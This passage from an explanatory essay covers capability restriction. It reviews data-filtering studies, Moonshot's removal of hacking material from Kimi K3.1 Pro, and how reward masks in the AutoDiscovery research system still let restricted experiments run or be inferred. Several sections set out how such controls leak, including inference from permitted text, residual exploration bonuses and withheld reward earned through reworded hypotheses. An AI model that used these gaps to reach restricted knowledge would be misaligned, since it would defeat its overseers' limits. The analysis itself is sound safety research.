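Later research has mostly confirmed that language models have this ability. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that language models can use facts stated earlier in their training to make inferences about data that shows a behaviour without describing it.

Other studies examine what models infer about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that, after training on choices such as always taking the risky option, could report that they were risk-taking. In an example from *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave more generally as if it belonged to the 19th century. These findings show that models learn more than their examples state, but a model's description of its own habits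 is only indirect evidence about withheld facts. No one appears to have repeated the five tasks on the strongest models of 2026, so it isn't clear how much more those models could recover.

### Filters that held up

Experiments that delete whole subjects from a model's training data have had more encouraging results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from scratch, with and without text on biology topics that could help someone cause harm. Their strictest automatic filter deleted any document containing at least two terms from a list. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents used in pretraining, the long first stage of training. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the deleted topics and showed no loss of ability on other subjects.

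The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand, but the original training used about 1,800 times as many tokens as this fine-tuning.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an experiment in removing medicine from training data while trying to keep biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing a dangerous subject and keeping related ones. The researchers deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss on the subjects meant to be kept. These models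 predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents deleted, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

Both ratios grew with the size of the model. This is some evidence against the worry that larger models will infer whatever a filter removes, since a model good at such inferences should have narrowed the gap. But the largest model in the study was very small by the standards of 2026.

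Loss masking, one version of Rathi and Radford's filter, works rather like a bonus mask. A language model trains by predicting each token in a text, and each error adjusts its parameters. Loss masking ignores errors on the medical tokens, but the model still reads those tokens when it predicts the permitted ones that follow. The model is therefore never trained to predict a medical term, but Rathi and Radford point out that it might still learn something about the term if that helps it predict the rest of the sentence. Their other version replaces each medical token with a blank, so the model can't read it, but this makes the surrounding text less coherent.

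A bonus mask is weaker than either version because it doesn't filter the training data at all. At the other extreme, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals during pretraining, also adjusted the model to predict such text worse. With a model of 1 billion parameters, restoring the missing knowledge took more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. The corresponding change to an exploration bonus would be to replace the mask's zero with a penalty, although a penalty would affect only where the agent goes, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's adjustment directly changes what the model knows.

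All of these methods depend on recognizing the unwanted text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains that a lenient filter misses some dangerous text, while a strict one also deletes useful text, much as a wide buffer around a restricted office also keeps the robot out of part of the corridor. Its method steers the unwanted knowledge into a chosen part of the network during training and then sets that part to zero. When some of the labels were wrong, this removed the unwanted knowledge more thoroughly than filtering did.

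The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a model can't produce information absent from its pretraining unless someone supplies it later, in further training or in a prompt. This claim is consistent with the Paris experiment only if "information" includes whatever the remaining text implies, because the fine-tuning examples left out the city's name but still contained the information that identified it.

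### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A less clear-cut case came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large commercial model that succeeded Kimi K3. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, the files that let anyone run and modify the model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training but kept general programming, because it did not want an open release to extend what AI could do in cyberattacks.

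Moonshot tested the effect of the removal on its own set of tasks, which involve exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an article for The Next Web. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent.

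The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but took away only about a sixth of the 57-point gain over Kimi K3. The released model was still far better at these tasks than its predecessor.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's own account, in which the ability rose steadily as the company trained the model for longer. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the mid-training data, which the model reads after its main pretraining, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed the text and the tasks together, so the scores don't show how much difference each made. Removing the tasks is especially relevant to a mask, because the model then earned no reward for practising the restricted skill but still earned rewards for programming.

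There are at least three possible explanations for the 81 per cent, and they are compatible with one another.

The model may have derived the skill from general programming knowledge. Exploiting a flaw requires understanding what a program does, including how it handles input its author didn't expect, and a model learns much of this by writing and repairing ordinary software. The test also supplies the program's source code and a short hint, so the model doesn't have to remember the flaw. This explanation is the closest of the three to the Paris experiment.

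The removal may also have been incomplete. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Moonshot did no new pretraining and began removing material only at the mid-training stage. Anything Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining therefore remained. Even small amounts of leftover material can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. But leftover pretraining can't explain the improvement on its own, since Kimi K3 had the same pretraining and solved only a third of the tasks. Either something in the later training must have made that knowledge more useful, or the later data contained security material that the filter missed.

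A more capable model might also do better at almost any long task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, and reports gains in every domain. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, however, the score rose only from 56 to 61 per cent, a much smaller gain than the one in hacking. Greater general capability could still explain the hacking gain, because small improvements at each step compound over a long task. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, raising its success rate per step from 94.7 to 99 per cent raises its success rate on the whole task from 34 to 82 per cent.

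Kimi K3 may also be a poor yardstick. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it in July 2026 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that the model was far behind the leading American models on cyber tasks, and suggested that distillation, training on the output of other models, may be the reason. If that output contained little about hacking, Kimi K3's score was low for its general ability, and some of the later gain was just catching up.

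The comparison between the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most informative part of the evidence, because they differ mainly in the removed material. It shows that removal at those two stages had a real but limited effect. Moonshot could find out how much of the remaining ability came from inference only by repeating the pretraining without security material and then giving the model the same later training. That would be very expensive for a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

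### Facts to derive and facts to look up

One likely reason removal worked much better for medicine than for hacking is that only some facts can be worked out from others. Let $F$ be a withheld fact and $D$ everything the model can still read. The conditional entropy $H(F \mid D)$ is the uncertainty about $F$, in bits, that an ideal reasoner would still have after studying $D$. It plays the same role here as the irreducible uncertainty about an office.

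If the restricted office has a four-digit door code and all 10,000 codes are equally likely, a model with no information about it has 13.3 bits of uncertainty. If a surviving document shows that the digits add up to 20, that leaves 633 codes, or 9.3 bits. If another shows that the code ends in 5, that leaves 73, or 6.2 bits. No model, however capable, can narrow the code down further from these documents, because nothing in them distinguishes the 73 codes. By contrast, enough distances reduce the uncertainty about the identity of City 50337 almost to zero.

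Many medical facts are more like the door code. People had to measure the right dose of a drug or the outcome of a trial, and general biology only narrows the possibilities. Whether a program has a certain flaw, by contrast, follows from its code. This distinction may also help explain why filters work better on broad domains, which contain thousands of separate facts, than on narrow behaviours that a model can assemble from skills it needs anyway.

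This explanation fits the results, but the experiments differ in other ways. The medical models were more than a thousand times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and their developers filtered the text from the start of training onward. A cleaner test would filter one subject from a large model's entire training, then compare its answers to questions that can be worked out from the remaining text with its answers to those that can't.

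A model may be unable to work out an answer even when the remaining text determines it. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but recovering them can take an impractical amount of computation. The entropy limits what any model can recover, and how close a model gets to that limit depends on its ability. A filter that hides a derivable fact from today's models may therefore fail with later ones, even if the training text stays the same.

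A fact that the model would have to look up is safer than one it can work out, but only while the model has no way to look it up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone provided it in the prompt, as a search tool might. An agent with a search tool may fetch restricted documents to earn a curiosity bonus. A mask could supplement the filter by removing that bonus, though it wouldn't remove any task reward. If the agent can derive the fact from permitted documents, the mask never applies, because the agent doesn't need to fetch restricted ones.

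## AutoDiscovery, a research system rewarded for surprise

A language model that can run its own analyses can look for a missing fact in data instead of inferring it from text. AutoDiscovery, a system from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does this for a reward much like an information-gain bonus. Its search rule is simple enough that one can calculate what a mask would change. A follow-up study compared changing the system's reward with filtering its hypotheses, which is close to the choice a designer of restrictions would face.

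### From a hypothesis to a reward

AutoDiscovery needs only a dataset and chooses its own research questions, whereas most automated research systems need a user to provide one. Majumder and Agarwal describe the system in *AutoDS* (2025), which uses its earlier name.

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several copies of a language model, each with its own instructions. One proposes an experiment on the data, and another states a hypothesis that predicts the outcome. A third writes a Python program for the experiment, and the system runs it. Other copies summarize the output and check that the program followed the plan. If the code fails, the copy that wrote it gets up to six attempts. Testing one hypothesis takes 75 seconds on average.

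The reward depends on how far the results move the model's belief in the hypothesis. To measure the belief beforehand, the system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results, and counts the "true" answers. It then asks another 30 times with the results in the prompt. If the counts are $k_{\text{before}}$ and $k_{\text{after}}$, and $n$ is 30, the average beliefs are

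$$\mu_{\text{before}} = \frac{1 + k_{\text{before}}}{2 + n}, \qquad \mu_{\text{after}} = \frac{1 + k_{\text{before}} + k_{\text{after}}}{2 + 2n}$$

The hypothesis counts as a surprise, and earns the system a reward of 1, if the average crosses 0.5. Suppose the model first answers "true" 21 times out of 30, for an average of 0.69. If it answers "true" only 3 times after seeing the results, the average falls to 0.40 and the system earns the reward. With 12 "true" answers, the average falls only to 0.55 and the reward is 0.

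### The tree search

Each new hypothesis grows out of an earlier one, so the hypotheses form a tree. When the model writes a new one, its prompt contains the experiments and results on the whole branch above it. To decide which part of the tree to extend, the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It gives each hypothesis $H$ a score:

$$\text{UCT}(H) = \frac{1}{N(H)}\sum_{h \in \text{subtree}(H)} S(h) \;+\; C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(H_{\text{parent}})}{N(H)}}$$

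Here $S(h)$ is 1 if hypothesis $h$ was a surprise and 0 if not. The subtree of $H$ is $H$ and all its descendants, and $N(H)$ is the number of visits to that subtree, each of which tests one hypothesis. The first term is therefore the average surprise in the subtree. The second term is large for a subtree with few visits, and the constant $C$ sets its weight.

The search starts at the top of the tree. Each hypothesis has a limit on its number of children, and the limit grows with its visits. If the current hypothesis is below its limit, the model writes a new child for it. Otherwise the search moves to the child with the highest score and repeats the check there. After testing the new hypothesis, the system adds the reward and one visit to the totals of every hypothesis on the path back to the top.

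### How well it works

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with up to 500 hypotheses per run. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than the other search methods they tried, and it came first on 17 of the datasets.

Greedy search, one of the other methods, sets $C$ to zero and always extends the hypothesis with the highest average surprise. It did worse with GPT-4o but equally well with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers suspect that o4-mini proposes fewer duplicate experiments, so the search benefits less from a term that pushes it elsewhere.

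They also asked people to judge more than 500 of the system's surprises, and 67 per cent surprised the judges too. For three other searches, which rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising, interesting or useful, the figure was between 11 and 21 per cent. The paper describes the judges as domain experts, but the researchers recruited them for having an advanced degree in a technical subject, and some knew little about the relevant field. The judges found the hypotheses from all four searches about equally interesting and useful. The reward is therefore a good proxy for human surprise, but the study doesn't show that it leads to more valuable discoveries.

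Ai2 opened a hosted version in February 2026. By the end of May, researchers had used it to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026). In one run on breast cancer data, the system tested whether mutations in the gene TP53 are rarer than expected by chance among patients with a mutation in another gene, PIK3CA. The results moved its average belief from 0.50 to 0.82, and it then explored related hypotheses.

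### A mask that acts after the experiment

Suppose a hospital runs the system on patient records and marks every hypothesis about inherited disease as restricted. The obvious mask sets $S(h)$ to zero for those hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues don't discuss masks. The analysis that follows applies a mask to their formula, and no experiment has tested it.

The system calculates the reward only after measuring the model's belief with the results in the prompt. By then the program has run, one copy of the model has summarized the output, and another has answered 30 questions about it. Masking the reward therefore happens too late to keep the system from obtaining the result.

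The user learns it too, because the hosted version lists every tested hypothesis in a table. Ai2 deletes the uploaded dataset after seven days but keeps the hypotheses, code and results.

The delivery robot could predict from its map that the office would give no reward, but AutoDiscovery doesn't predict the reward for a new hypothesis. Masking that reward can therefore affect only how often the search returns to that hypothesis's part of the tree.

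The researchers ran into an accidental restriction with the same flaw. OpenAI's servers occasionally rejected requests about datasets that involved race or gender as possible violations of its usage policy. In the paper's example, the rejection came only after the program had run and drawn its chart. The chart showed how often people of different ages and cultures follow a majority, so the rejection was probably a mistake.

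### The visit-count term survives

The second term of the score is itself an exploration bonus, and masking the surprise reward leaves it in place. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the parent has 100 visits. A masked hypothesis with one visit scores

$$0 + \sqrt{2 \ln 100} \approx 3.03$$

A sibling with 50 visits, 40 per cent of them surprises, scores $0.4 + 0.43 = 0.83$, so the search returns to the masked hypothesis. Without the mask, a surprise would have given that hypothesis a score of 4.03, so the mask doesn't change the choice.

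If the hypotheses below the masked one also earn no reward, the masked hypothesis's score falls to 0.96 after ten visits and 0.84 after 13. It doesn't drop below the sibling's score until about the 14th visit.

Each of these visits tests a new hypothesis that the model wrote with the restricted experiment's result in its prompt. If the new hypotheses are also restricted, the system accumulates restricted knowledge for 13 more experiments without earning any reward for surprise.

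Over a full run, the mask reduces the number of tests a branch gets. Suppose the search has two branches, and 40 per cent of the tests in each would be surprises. Without a mask, each branch gets about 250 of the 500 tests. If the designer masks one completely, that branch gets about 39. This number depends on $C$, and is about 14 when $C$ is 0.5 and 89 when $C$ is 2.

A programmer could make the problem worse by also leaving masked tests out of the visit counts. The count for the masked branch would then never rise, so its bonus would never shrink and the search would keep returning to it.

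Setting $C$ to zero removes the bonus, and the results with o4-mini suggest that, with some models, the search may find almost as many surprises without it. A designer could also bar the search from extending restricted hypotheses. This is a hard constraint rather than a mask, and it prevents follow-up experiments on a restricted hypothesis but not the first experiment.

Agarwal and colleagues revised the system in February 2026, and two of their changes would affect a mask in opposite directions. The first makes the reward proportional to the size of the shift in belief. Under the old rule, masked hypotheses and unsurprising ones both earned zero. Most ordinary hypotheses now earn something, so setting a masked hypothesis's reward to zero is a stronger deterrent. The second change would weaken the mask, because it lets the system extend several hypotheses at once. In a run that extended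 five at a time, a masked hypothesis would need only the fifth-highest score to get another experiment.

### Reward from permitted descendants

The first term of the score covers the whole subtree, so a restricted hypothesis also gets credit for permitted ones below it. Suppose a restricted hypothesis was a surprise and has nine permitted descendants, six of them surprises. Its average is 7/10 without the mask and 6/10 with it. The masked office likewise had a high value because it led to the storeroom.

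The effect here goes further, because the robot merely passed through the office, whereas the model uses the restricted result to write the permitted hypotheses. It probably relies on that result heavily. In one check, Agarwal and colleagues took a hypothesis that GPT-4o believed strongly, that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, and put 25 facts for it and 25 against it in the prompt. The average belief fell from 0.96 to 0.51, as if the model had held no opinion beforehand. (The system's own formula, which combines the earlier answers with the later ones, gave 0.74.)

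A programmer could stop rewards from passing up to restricted hypotheses. The search would then be less likely to return to them, although the visit-count term would remain.

Masked zeros also lower the averages of permitted hypotheses higher in the tree. If a permitted hypothesis has ten tests in its subtree and four surprises, two of them restricted, the mask halves its average from 0.4 to 0.2. The search will then tend to neglect that hypothesis, along with permitted questions that have nothing to do with inherited disease. The designer loses some permitted discoveries, and the mask doesn't prevent the restricted discoveries that lowered the average.

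The system can also earn the withheld reward elsewhere, as the agent did by waiting at the alarm machine. A permitted hypothesis about prescriptions would earn the full reward even if it implied the answer to a restricted one about inherited disease. AutoDiscovery makes this easier because it compares every result with the model's original belief, ignoring what the system has found since. A slightly reworded hypothesis can therefore earn a reward even if the system already has the answer.

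### Surprises that earlier findings had anticipated

In June 2026, some of the same researchers measured how often this happens (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*). They remeasured the model's belief in each hypothesis with the 25 most similar earlier findings in the prompt. They counted a surprise as lasting only if the experiment still moved the belief by at least 0.3 from this new starting point.

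They made three runs of 200 hypotheses on each of five datasets. A run averaged 85.1 surprises by the original standard and 31.8 fewer by the new one, a net fall of about 37 per cent. The earlier findings removed 53.5 per cent of the original surprises, but they also created new ones, equal to 16 per cent of the original number, by moving the model's belief away from the eventual result.

Human experts saw a similar pattern. They were shown the five earlier findings most similar to each surprise, and judged that these largely implied 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience (29.5 per cent) and 8 of 32 in social science (25 per cent). Because the samples are small, the true rates could be from about 13 to 44 per cent.

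When the researchers tried the natural remedy of rewarding only lasting surprises, the system explored different hypotheses but found nearly the same number of lasting surprises as before.

This is probably because the reward determines only which hypothesis the system builds on. The model writes several candidates for the next test, and the original system picks one at random, regardless of the reward.

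The researchers therefore replaced the random pick. A filter first rejects any candidate if the earlier findings move the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, since the system can probably predict the result. The system then chooses the remaining candidate least similar to the hypotheses it has already tested. It also removes duplicates during the search instead of afterwards.

In runs of 500 hypotheses, these changes together raised the number of lasting surprises by 30.6 per cent, or about 41 per run. Much of the gain came from removing duplicates. The full method found 13.4 per cent more lasting surprises than a search that only removed duplicates, and it did about equally well with the old reward and the new one.

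The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because the same model, given the same kind of prompt, both filtered the candidates and classified surprises as lasting or not. The researchers also warn that their method may discard hypotheses worth revisiting, for example when the evidence conflicts.

### Filtering before testing

A candidate hypothesis exists as text before the system runs any code for it, so the hospital's designer can discard restricted candidates at that point. Unlike masking the reward, this prevents the experiment and its result. It also keeps the hypothesis out of the tree, so the search can't return to it or build on it.

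However, the follow-up doesn't prove that masks have no effect on a search. Its old and new standards agreed on about 70 per cent of hypotheses, so switching rewards was a mild change. A mask removes the whole reward for a subject, which reduced the restricted tests from 250 to 39 in the two-branch example.

The follow-up's filter only has to compare two measurements of the model's belief. A filter for restricted hypotheses would have to recognize a subject however the model words it, so it could fail even where the follow-up's filter succeeds.

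AutoDiscovery also differs from the agents that bonus masks were meant for in that its reward guides a single search and never changes the model's parameters. An agent that trains on its rewards might gradually learn to propose fewer masked hypotheses, so a mask could work better for that agent than for AutoDiscovery. The agent's first experiments, before it learned this, would still produce restricted results.

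Some newer systems evaluate hypotheses or experiments in advance, so a mask can be applied earlier. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes EpiCompass, in which a model writes four candidates and selects the one it expects to yield the most progress. Removing this step from an already simplified version of the system lowered accuracy from 54.6 to 47.8 per cent on a benchmark of altered physical laws.

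A designer could instruct EpiCompass to rate restricted candidates as having no promise. But the model evaluates candidates partly by whether the data collected so far support them, so it might answer a restricted question in the process of rejecting it. The designer would have to filter out restricted candidates before the model compares them with the data.

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and Choi, 2026) calculates the expected information gain from an experiment before choosing it. A designer could apply a target mask by leaving restricted unknowns out of that calculation, but an experiment chosen for other reasons could still reveal them, as the corridor light did.

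*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that already filters hypotheses for safety before they are tested. The hypotheses compete in a tournament, and human scientists test some of the best in the laboratory. The system rejects unsafe research goals. It also excludes unsafe hypotheses from the tournament, stops developing them and hides them from the user. This works well if the danger lies in the experimental result, but if the idea itself is dangerous, the model has already produced it by the time the filter acts.

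No filter on experiments can stop a system from inferring a restricted result from permitted ones, as the language models did when they identified Paris from distances. In the follow-up, 25 earlier findings removed more than half of the original surprises. The share would probably be lower for restricted hypotheses, because a filter by subject would also block the experiments most similar to them.

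The hospital could estimate its own share by adapting the follow-up's method. It would ask a separate copy of the model about the restricted hypotheses, first without the permitted findings and then with them, and record how much its beliefs change. A large change would mean that the permitted findings point towards an answer. Someone would still have to run the restricted experiment to find out whether that answer is right.
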